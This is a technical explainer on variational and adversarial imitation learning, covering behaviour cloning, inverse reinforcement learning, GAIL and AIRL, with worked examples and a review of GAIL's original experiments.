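# Variational and adversarial imitation learning: the policy as a generative model of behaviour

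## Imitation as fitting a probability distribution to behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of an expert performing it. The expert may be a surgeon, a driver or, quite often in research, another program. The records, called demonstrations, list the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the aim as approximating the expert's way of acting from such data. In the version of the problem that Ho and Ermon (2016) posed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the program has only the demonstrations and can neither query the expert further nor receive a score for doing well. The lack of a score distinguishes imitation learning from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against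 a numerical reward.

Running a program that has learned to act produces a record of the same kind as the demonstrations. Imitation then becomes the statistical problem of making the two records follow the same probability distribution. Researchers had already built two well-known kinds of model for matching distributions, mostly for images, and imitation learning borrowed both. Adversarial methods train the program against a classifier that separates its behaviour from the expert's. Variational methods infer a hidden quantity behind the data, in this case the reward the expert was pursuing.

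### A driver on an icy lane

A driver is heading home on an icy road. The car can be in one of three *states* (road, ditch or home), and the trip ends when it reaches home. The driver has two *actions*, slow and fast. The *dynamics*, P(s′|s,a), give the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. On the road, going slow always gets the car home, while going fast gets it home with probability 0.6 and puts it in the ditch with probability 0.4. From the ditch, going slow returns the car to the road and going fast leaves it there with its wheels spinning. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

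A *reward*, R(s,a), scores each step. Say −2 for going slow on the road (it wastes time), −1 for going fast there, and −9 for any step in the ditch. Later rewards count for less: each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ, which is one half here to keep the arithmetic easy. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted total reward expected after taking it and then following the policy. Q-values obey the *Bellman equation*:

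Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

where the average runs over the next state, from the dynamics, and the next action, from the policy. Suppose the driver goes slow at every step after the present one. Then Q(road, slow) is simply −2, because the trip ends there. In the ditch, Q(ditch, slow) = −9 + ½ × (−2) = −10. Going fast on the road gives −1 + ½ × 0.4 × (−10) = −3. So slow is better by one point, although fast has the better immediate reward.

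The equation can also be solved for the reward. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next, which is −2, from the Q-value of −3 gives −1, the reward for going fast. A reward computed from Q-values in this way is an *implied reward*, and several imitation methods depend on it.

### What running a policy produces

A trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes its probability as a product:

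p(τ) = p(s₀) ∏ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

with one pair of factors for every step. Suppose a policy goes slow on the road nine times in ten and tosses a coin in the ditch. Starting from the road, the trip "fast into the ditch, slow back out, slow home" has probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.018.

*Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) describes generative models as learning the distribution underlying a dataset, which lets them generate new data points with similar characteristics. The product above fits that description, although training changes only π. The starting state and the dynamics belong to the environment. The ice affects how the car moves whether or not anybody has written down the dynamics. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) concludes that "a policy represents a generative model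 for the behavioural data".

A policy generates only actions, one state at a time. Generating whole trajectories also requires the real environment or a simulator, and sometimes neither is available. Chan and van der Schaar work on intensive-care decisions, where nobody can try out a half-trained policy on patients. Their method therefore learns *offline*, from the recorded data alone, whereas *online* methods also act in the environment while they learn.

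### Behaviour cloning as maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a generative model: choose the parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible. For one trajectory, the logarithm turns the product into sums:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log P(s′|s,a) + Σ log π(a|s)

The first two terms do not contain the policy, so making the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible means maximising the last sum, the log-probability of the expert's actions at the expert's states. This is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) treats the same loss as classification when actions are discrete and as regression when they are continuous. Because maximising the last sum does not require knowing the dynamics, behaviour cloning can run offline.

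In the ice example, suppose that nine of ten recorded drivers chose slow and one chose fast, and that the fast driver got home by luck. The maximum-likelihood policy goes slow on the road with probability 0.9. None of the ten trips went into the ditch, so the likelihood doesn't depend on what the policy does there. If two policies differ only in the ditch, where one goes slow and the other fast, behaviour cloning scores them equally, even though the first always gets home eventually and the second strands the car in four trips out of a hundred.

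The *occupancy measure* ρ(s,a) picks up the difference. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The policy that spins its wheels has an occupancy of 0.04 for the pair (ditch, fast). The other policy has an occupancy of zero for that pair and about 0.02 for (ditch, slow). Ho and Ermon build on an earlier theorem that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its total over actions in state s recovers the policy, so two policies with the same occupancy measure must be the same policy.

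In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) observe that adversarial methods do much better than behaviour cloning on few demonstrations, even though both recover the expert exactly at their optimum. They compare the methods using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, which is zero only when p and q agree. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence of the policy's action probabilities from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL compare ρ for the policy with ρ for the expert, so they also account for the states that the policy's own actions lead to.

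*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) derives behaviour cloning from a divergence between entire trajectory distributions, which is consistent with the account above. The dynamics cancel in the log ratio of two trajectory probabilities, leaving only the log ratios of action probabilities, summed along the expert's trajectories. Ke and colleagues also prove that the divergence between time-averaged state-action distributions can never exceed the divergence between trajectory distributions. A cloning loss at its minimum possible value therefore forces the visited states to match. A small error per step gives a much weaker guarantee, because errors add up over the length of the trajectory. A policy that has drifted off the expert's states must also act where nobody showed it what to do, a problem known as compounding error.

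The direction of the divergence also matters. KL from the expert to the policy becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the expert did, but it puts no explicit penalty on actions the expert would never take. Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A bell curve of fixed width, fitted to the steering angles with this divergence, has its centre between the two, which steers the car into the obstacle. Minimising the reverse divergence, from policy to expert, would centre the curve on one side. The failure is partly due to the bell curve, because a policy flexible enough to have two peaks could fit both sides by maximum likelihood and avoid the obstacle.

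Matching occupancy measures requires knowing which states the policy visits, which usually means running it. An exact match would also be a bad target. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, most entries of the expert's measured occupancy are zero only for lack of data, so a policy that matched it exactly could never do anything the recordings missed. The ten trips above contain no ditch, but an expert who goes fast one time in ten will sometimes end up there and need to get out. Practical methods therefore penalise differences in occupancy smoothly.

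### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

Copying reproduces how an expert solves a task, while *inverse reinforcement learning* addresses why, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put it, by inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. A reward function can be more useful than a copied policy when conditions change. If the ice melts and driving fast becomes safe, a cloned policy still drives slowly, whereas anyone who knew the driver's reward could work out that driving fast now carries a penalty of 1 and driving slowly a penalty of 2.

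However, infinitely many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every reward on the icy lane is doubled, slow is still the best choice. If every reward is zero, all policies are optimal, including the expert's. Real experts are also inconsistent. If we assumed that the expert always acts optimally, the single fast trip in the data would rule out every reward under which slow is the better choice.

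A common repair assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, who takes better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. With the Q-values −2 and −3 from above, the expert picks either action with equal probability when β = 0, picks slow 73% of the time when β = 1, and picks it 95% of the time when β = 3. Each candidate reward now assigns a probability to the demonstrations. Bayes' rule multiplies this probability by a prior, which states how plausible each reward was beforehand, and rescales the result to give a *posterior* distribution over rewards. Chan and van der Schaar take this set-up from work by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. A posterior is attractive because it keeps all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, each with its weight, while other methods choose one.

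It does not remove the ambiguity, though. Nine slow choices in ten are consistent with a β of about 2.2 and a gap of 1 between the Q-values, or equally with a β of 1 and a gap of 2.2. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, so separating the two depends on the prior or an assumption about β. The calculation is also demanding, because each candidate reward has its own Q-values, which have to be found by solving a reinforcement-learning problem. Exact calculation is feasible only in small environments.

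### Two models borrowed from image generation

The *variational autoencoder* (VAE) came first. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) assume that each data point x, such as an image, arises in two steps. First a hidden variable z is drawn from a simple prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian in several dimensions, and then x is drawn from p(x|z). A neural network called the *decoder* computes p(x|z). Maximum likelihood requires p(x), but computing it means averaging p(x|z) over every possible z, which is intractable. The posterior p(z|x), the distribution of hidden values that could have produced a given x, is intractable for the same reason.

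Their answer is *variational inference*, which replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. A second network, the *encoder*, reads x and outputs the mean and variance of an approximate posterior q(z|x). The following identity then holds for any encoder:

log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q

Since a divergence is never negative, the ELBO (*evidence lower bound*) is always at or below the log-likelihood. Improving the encoder shrinks the gap, and improving the decoder raises the bound. The first term of the ELBO favours accurate reconstruction of x from its code z. The second keeps the codes close to the prior, because the trained model will generate new images from codes drawn from the prior.

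Two further techniques make this practical. First, older methods ran a slow sampling procedure separately for each data point, but a trained encoder produces q(z|x) for any input in one pass. This is called *amortised inference* because the work of learning to infer is done once and shared across inputs. Second, because gradients cannot pass through a random draw, Kingma and Welling write z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a fixed distribution. Gradients can then reach the encoder through μ and σ, so training can adjust the encoder and decoder together to maximise the same objective.

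*Generative adversarial networks* (GANs) do without the likelihood altogether. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train a *generator* G, which turns random noise z into a sample G(z), and a *discriminator* D, which outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

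Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training alternates between one or more gradient steps for the discriminator, on a mixture of real and generated samples, and one step for the generator. They used a single step for each, which requires the least computation.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). Substituting this into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their even mixture. The divergence is zero only when generated and real data have the same distribution, in which case D outputs one half everywhere.

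The accompanying convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that each update improves the generated distribution directly. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still classes the usual remedies as practical methods without a guarantee of finding the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a discriminator that confidently rejects every early sample leaves the generator almost no gradient, so they proposed training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. They also noted that if G trains for too long without updates to D, it can collapse, producing nearly the same output for many different noise inputs.

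A policy's action probabilities π(a|s) are explicit, so it can be trained directly by maximum likelihood, without an encoder or an adversary. Its occupancy measure is more like a GAN's output distribution. Running the policy in the environment produces samples from it, but calculating it requires knowing the dynamics. Adversarial training is well suited to comparing occupancy measures because a classifier needs only samples.

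### How far the comparison carries over

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, uses the GAN framework almost unchanged. The expert's occupancy measure replaces the real data, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes, and the policy running in its environment replaces the generator. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures, minus a bonus for randomness in the policy.

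Chan and van der Schaar contrast this with their own method, AVRIL, in which the expert's reward is the hidden variable. An encoder takes a state and outputs a mean and variance for the reward, while a second network outputs Q-values, which define a Boltzmann policy. They describe AVRIL as analogous to a VAE, "though to be clear not exactly", and GAIL as an instance of the GAN framework.

The comparison between AVRIL and a VAE does need qualifying. A VAE's decoder receives only the code z, so z must carry the information. AVRIL's policy network receives the state directly and could predict actions well without any reward, and only an added constraint links the policy to the reward. A VAE also has a separate code for each image, whereas AVRIL's single reward function is meant to account for all the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues describe AVRIL as a VAE without qualification, but they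 judge that its design lacks robust theoretical grounding and that its results tend to be worse than those of the GAN-based methods.

Chan and van der Schaar claim two advantages for AVRIL over adversarial methods. Its hidden reward has a meaningful interpretation, which they say is non-existent in adversarial methods, and its training avoids alternating min-max updates. The first claim is fair to GAIL but too broad for adversarial methods in general, since AIRL is an adversarial method built to recover a reward. Even when a method returns a reward, the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning means it may not be the expert's. The second claim is only important if the instability known from image models is as serious in imitation and hard to fix. It is also hard to attribute any difference in performance to the objective alone, because GAIL training requires interaction with the environment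 and AVRIL training does not. If AVRIL is only loosely a VAE, it is also unclear whether the distribution it returns is still a posterior over rewards in any useful sense.

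## Imitation by fooling a classifier

Ho and Ermon developed GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which they criticised for needing too much computation. Many inverse methods guess a reward, solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem to see how an agent with that reward would behave, adjust the guess and repeat. The result is a reward function, which explains the expert's behaviour but doesn't specify how to act, so another round of reinforcement learning has to follow. Learning a reward first seems wasteful if the goal is a policy. Ho and Ermon worked out mathematically which policy this process leads to, then designed GAIL to look for a policy of that kind directly.

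### From rewards to occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon use a cost c(s,a), which is a reward with its sign flipped. E_π[c] is the discounted total cost of following policy π, and E_E[c] is the expert's. They also use the *causal entropy* H(π), the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is large when a policy acts randomly. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning chooses c to solve

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π { E_π[c] − H(π) } − E_E[c]

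A good c assigns low cost to the expert and high cost to every other policy. The *regulariser* ψ is a convex penalty on cost functions. A penalty is necessary because c can be any function and could otherwise overfit a small dataset. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π) for the chosen c.

Both stages become simpler when occupancy measures replace policies. The total cost is then Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a), which is linear in ρ. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, because they only have to be non-negative and satisfy a linear rule: visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Ho and Ermon also show that entropy is strictly concave as a function of ρ. The two stages therefore share a single function,

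L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s,a) (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a))

which is convex in ρ and concave in c. A function of this shape has a saddle point, and it makes no difference whether the maximisation over c or the minimisation over ρ comes first. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at the saddle point and reinforcement learning finds the policy. Strict concavity ensures that only one policy fits.

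Now take the maximisation over c first, with ρ fixed. The terms that contain c are Σ c(ρ − ρ_E) − ψ(c), and their maximum is by definition the *convex conjugate* of ψ, written ψ*. This gives Ho and Ermon's main result:

RL after IRL = the policy that minimises ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

The cost function no longer appears. The two-stage procedure amounts to bringing the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's while keeping the learner's policy as random as possible, and ψ determines how to measure closeness.

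The simplest case is a constant ψ, which penalises nothing. If the two occupancy measures differ at any pair (s,a), c can grow without limit there, so ψ* is infinite unless they match exactly. The problem becomes maximising entropy subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair. Each c(s,a) is then the Lagrange multiplier for one of these constraints. Finding the right multipliers is the *dual* of the original problem, and in this sense inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of matching occupancy measures. The duality also explains why the older algorithms need so much computation. They repeatedly adjust the multipliers and re-solve the original problem, which is sensible when that problem is easy, but here it is a full reinforcement-learning problem.

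Ho and Ermon prove the result for finite sets of states and actions. Convexity in ρ doesn't imply convexity in the weights of a neural network, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the target it identifies.

### A penalty that turns into a classifier

Exact matching is a bad target when demonstrations are few. Earlier methods, called *apprenticeship learning*, avoided it by allowing only costs built from a short list of hand-picked features. In Ho and Ermon's terms, these methods use a ψ that is zero for costs of that form and infinite for all others. They can train large neural networks, but they compare the learner with the expert only through averages of the chosen features. If the only feature is speed, for example, a learner can match the expert's average while driving fast on the bends and slowly on the straights.

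GAIL's penalty allows any cost function that is negative everywhere:

ψ_GA(c) = E_E[g(c(s,a))], where g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ)

It looks arbitrary, but it makes the conjugate easy to calculate. For each state-action pair, the conjugate requires the c that maximises c(ρ_π − ρ_E) − ρ_E g(c). Substituting g cancels the two terms in ρ_E c and leaves

ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ)

Since c is negative, eᶜ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Let it be the probability that the pair came from the learner, so that c = log(1 − D), where D is the probability that it came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round.) Summing over all pairs gives

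ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D: E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

The right-hand side is the standard objective for training a classifier to tell expert pairs from learner pairs, and it is also the discriminator's objective in a GAN. Other classification losses lead to other penalties, and Ho and Ermon give a general recipe for deriving the penalty from the loss.

The GAN results therefore carry over. The best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus λH(π), where λ sets the weight on randomness. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the square root of this divergence is a metric, although Ho and Ermon describe the divergence itself as one. The difference doesn't affect their argument, which needs only that the divergence is zero exactly when the two measures agree. A learner that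 drives it to zero has copied the expert completely, which matching a few feature averages doesn't guarantee.

### The training loop

GAIL starts with two randomly initialised networks, a policy and a discriminator. In each round, the policy acts in the environment and the program records the states and actions. One gradient step then raises the discriminator's output, D, on the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it on the policy's. Finally, the program gives each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D) and updates the policy by reinforcement learning.

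In an image GAN, the last step would be ordinary backpropagation. The generator's output is a differentiable function of its weights, so the gradient can flow from the discriminator through the image to the generator. A policy's weights affect the discriminator's input partly through the states the policy reaches. Those states depend on unknown dynamics, so the gradient can't be backpropagated through them.

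Reinforcement learning gets around this with the policy gradient,

E_π[ ∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a) ]

which needs only samples. It makes an action more likely when a high discounted total of rewards tends to follow it. The total matters because the evidence against an action often arrives late. A walking robot that leans slightly too far forward may look like the expert at that moment. Half a second later it is on the floor, in states the expert never visits, where the discriminator easily identifies it and the rewards are low. The Q-value carries those low rewards back to the lean.

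The best argument for GAIL over behaviour cloning, where errors compound, is that GAIL trains on the states the learner actually reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.

Policy gradient estimates are noisy, and a large step in a bad direction can ruin a policy. Ho and Ermon therefore use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. TRPO measures this change by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states just visited.

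The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so a policy can collect more of it by making an episode last longer. On the icy lane, arriving home ends the trip and its rewards, so the policy can collect more by shuttling between the road and the ditch. The derivation doesn't account for this because it assumes that trajectories never end. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a larger model, credits a later method called DAC with examining this kind of reward bias. TAD builds its reward from the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), which are negative for pairs that look more like the learner's than the expert's.

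### One state, two actions

Suppose there is a single state in which the expert goes left 80% of the time and the learner goes left 50% of the time. With only one decision to make, the occupancy measures are just these action probabilities. The best discriminator is

D(left) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615

D(right) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286

The reward is −log(1 − 0.615) = 0.96 for going left and −log(1 − 0.286) = 0.34 for going right. The learner's average reward is currently 0.65. Going left gives about 0.31 more than that and going right about 0.31 less, so the policy gradient makes going left more likely.

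If the discriminator stayed as it is, left would go on paying more and the learner would end up going left every time, which the expert doesn't do. Retraining the discriminator as the learner changes prevents this:

| Learner goes left | D(left) | D(right) | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
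| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The gap between the rewards shrinks as the learner approaches 80% and reverses beyond it. At 80% both actions receive the same reward, so the reward no longer favours changing the policy. Because the reward changes with the policy, GAIL can reproduce the expert's mixture of actions. Under a fixed reward that favoured left, the highest-scoring policy would always go left unless an entropy bonus prevented it. However, all the rewards in the table are for a perfect discriminator. A real one lags behind the policy, so training can overshoot and oscillate.

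### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging in difficulty from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. The humanoid has 17 controls and a state described by 376 numbers. For each task they trained an expert with TRPO on the true score, then recorded small sets of demonstrations, each about 50 state-action pairs long.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and with two apprenticeship-learning methods that use hand-picked features: feature expectation matching (FEM) and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL). All four methods trained policy networks of the same size. FEM and GTAL had as much practice in the environment as GAIL, while cloning had none. The table gives results for the smallest set of demonstrations on each of the six physics-simulator tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and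 the expert scores 100. Ho and Ermon did not report FEM or GTAL scores for Reacher.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 54 | 74 | 73 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | – | – | −61 |

On every task except Reacher, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance at all dataset sizes. On Humanoid it matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while cloning was still below 60% with 240. FEM and GTAL had as much practice as GAIL, so a difference in practice can't explain GAIL's lead over them. On Ant, both did worse than a random policy. But on Hopper, FEM matched the expert from four demonstrations, so a flexible discriminator is not always necessary.

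Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random, while cloning came close to the expert. With 11, the two performed about equally, and with 18, cloning was ahead again. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 improved GAIL's four-demonstration result by a statistically significant amount, but GAIL still did much worse than cloning. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every other task.

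"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" reports that GAIL always beat the other methods on the three classic control tasks (cart-pole, Acrobot and Mountain Car). In its detailed scores, however, FEM was marginally ahead on Mountain Car at three of the four dataset sizes, and several methods reached the maximum on the cart-pole.

For five of the nine tasks, the scores also don't show how much results vary between training runs. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs for the three classic tasks and Reacher, but report no repeated training for the other five. The spreads they give for those five show only how much a trained policy's score varies from one attempt to the next. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18, which suggests that the variation between training runs is large. GAIL's lead on Humanoid is too wide to be explained by such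 variation, but a single run is little evidence of how reliably an adversarial method trains.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The smallest Humanoid dataset held about 4,000 expert state-action pairs, whereas the policy generated 50,000 pairs in each of 1,500 training rounds, or 75 million in total. Even the cart-pole took 1.5 million. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true score, and they suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. GAIL therefore removes the need to write down a reward but hardly reduces the trial and error.

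### What else a classifier can compare

GAIL trains the policy only on the discriminator's rewards, never directly on the demonstrations. This makes the method easy to adapt, because a researcher can change the discriminator's input without changing the rest of the method. For instance, if nobody recorded the expert's actions, the discriminator can take pairs of successive states as input instead. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a method of this kind that works even from raw images.

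PateGAIL generates synthetic records of people's movements around a city. Real movement data is sensitive, so each user's discriminator trains locally on that user's data. Only the rewards, with random noise added for privacy, go to the central server that trains the policy. Behaviour cloning has no direct equivalent to this setup because it needs the expert's actions as labels.

Discriminator rewards are still used, often alongside other signals. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines a discriminator reward with a second training term that makes the policy copy a teacher policy's actions directly.

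### Why the finished discriminator holds no reward

After successful training, GAIL's discriminator does not reveal the expert's reward, even though GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning and trains its policy on a reward. The learner's occupancy measure then equals the expert's, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair and the reward is log 2, about 0.69, everywhere. If episodes have a fixed length, an agent trained from scratch on that reward would learn nothing, because every policy earns the same total.

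Stopping earlier doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) points out that the discriminator's log-odds equal the log of the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, so they compare the expert with one particular learner. In the example above, the expert's behaviour never changes, yet the reward for going left falls from 0.96 to 0.64 as the learner changes. When the learner goes left 90% of the time, the reward is higher for going right, although the expert prefers left.

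The saddle point includes a cost function, but when the entropy weight λ is small, that cost is nearly constant and provides little usable reward. The penalty g is smallest at a cost of −log 2, which corresponds to D = 0.5, and the cost stays there when the two occupancy measures match. With λ above zero they can't match exactly, because a constant reward would let the entropy bonus push the policy towards choosing at random. A small difference in reward has to counter that push. In the one-state example, the difference is λ log(0.8/0.2), or about 0.0014 when λ is 0.001. It favours the expert's preferred action, but noise in training would easily hide it. With λ at zero, as in nearly all of Ho and Ermon's experiments, the difference disappears.

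Kang shows that matching occupancy measures also doesn't justify fitting Q-values separately and computing the reward they imply. Matching can constrain only a weighted average of the errors in the Bellman equation, and errors of opposite sign can cancel in that average even when the equation fails at every state-action pair. AIRL gives the discriminator a special form intended to preserve a reward.

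An output near 0.5 doesn't prove that imitation has succeeded, either. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which players steer pegs with magnets from under the board. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 it would get by always outputting 0.5, and its accuracy was 55–60%. The policy still played badly, drifting to the centre and waiting there. On 99.65% of steps, it also issued commands at its limit of 1 metre per second, five times the expert's limit. A perfect discriminator would have separated the policy from the expert on speed alone, so the near-even output probably reflected a weak classifier. The researchers also froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate, to keep training stable.

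Even so, this discriminator had learned something about the game. When Sohm and colleagues moved the peg steadily away from the ball with everything else fixed, the output fell at every step, though only from 0.52 to 0.50. Staying near the ball is part of good play, and the expert's hand-written reward included a term for it. They don't attribute the poor result to GAIL in general, because the mismatch in speeds makes it hard to explain. They suggest probing discriminators this way to get ideas for hand-designed rewards.

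## Keeping a reward inside the adversarial game

GAIL's discriminator compares the expert with the learner, so its log-odds fall to zero once the two behave alike, and the reward disappears. The discriminator doesn't need to learn the learner's half of this comparison, because the learner's policy already outputs its action probabilities. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proposed inserting these probabilities into the discriminator, so that only the expert's half has to be learned. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) builds on this idea and aims to recover the expert's reward by the end of training.

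### Rewards as unnormalised probabilities

Finn and colleagues start from *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. In an environment without randomness, this model gives a trajectory with total reward R(τ) the probability

p_R(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

A trajectory τ with reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, so one extra point of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every feasible trajectory. This distribution is an *energy-based model* whose energy is minus the reward.

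The model is again fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward function that maximises the average of R(τ) − log Z over the demonstrations. The first term raises the reward of the expert's trajectories, while the second holds down the reward of all others, because Z grows whenever any trajectory's reward grows.

Z is the hard part to compute. Dynamic programming can compute it exactly in small problems, but if the problem is large or the dynamics are unknown, Z has to be estimated by sampling. One way is *importance sampling*, which means running a policy and averaging exp(R(τ))/p_π(τ), where p_π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under that policy. The estimate is correct on average if the policy can produce every feasible trajectory, but it is very noisy if the policy rarely produces the high-reward ones. An ideal policy would produce each trajectory with probability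 proportional to exp(R(τ)), so the ratio would always equal Z and a single run would be enough.

Finding that policy means minimising

KL(p_π ‖ p_R) = log Z − E_π[R(τ)] − H(π)

which is reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The policy is therefore a learned sampler for estimating Z during training and the imitator afterwards. *Guided cost learning*, an earlier method by Finn and others, alternates between improving the reward with the current estimate of Z and improving the policy with the current reward.

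### The same procedure as a GAN

The best discriminator between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is p_E(τ)/(p_E(τ) + p_π(τ)). Finn and colleagues keep the known p_π and put the energy-based model in place of the unknown p_E:

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + p_π(τ)), where f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

Training this GAN is provably the same as guided cost learning. The value of Z that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate. At that value, a gradient step on the classification loss changes the reward exactly as a step on the likelihood would. A policy that maximises log D − log(1 − D) also maximises R(τ) plus entropy, because the two objectives differ only by the constant log Z.

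At convergence D is one half everywhere, as in GAIL. But f still varies between trajectories, because the best f is log p_E(τ) for any policy. GAIL's discriminator never receives the policy's probabilities, so the reward is not separated from them.

This set-up also fits the reward and the policy with opposite KL divergences. In the earlier example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle on either side, a flexible reward function can have a peak on each side. A bell-curve policy trained on that reward will settle on one peak, whereas one trained by cloning steers into the obstacle. Finn and colleagues use this difference to explain why adversarial training can be worthwhile even when direct maximum likelihood is possible.

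If the environment is random, its transition probabilities multiply both p_R and p_π and cancel in D, so the discriminator still doesn't need the dynamics. However, the trajectory model then describes the expert strangely. On the icy lane, it gives "fast, home" a weight of 0.6 × exp(−1) = 0.22 and "slow, home" a weight of exp(−2) = 0.14. Trips through the ditch get almost no weight. The model therefore predicts that the driver goes fast 62% of the time, although going slow is better on average, because it treats a lucky outcome as something the driver could choose. Kang attributes the problem to the weighting, which adds up the scores along a trajectory and ignores the expected value of what follows each action.

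### AIRL's discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the trajectory version and found that it learned badly. A classifier of entire trajectories overfits easily, and its estimates are noisy. AIRL classifies single steps instead:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that the policy's reward is now

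log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Summed over a trajectory, this is the total of f plus an entropy bonus.

In the one-state example from the last section, the best f is log 0.8 for left and log 0.2 for right throughout training. With many states, the best f also includes the log of the ratio between how often the expert and the learner visit the state, so it keeps changing until their visits match. Kang therefore describes the one-step discriminator as a local substitute for the trajectory version, with suitable gradients, rather than a consequence of it.

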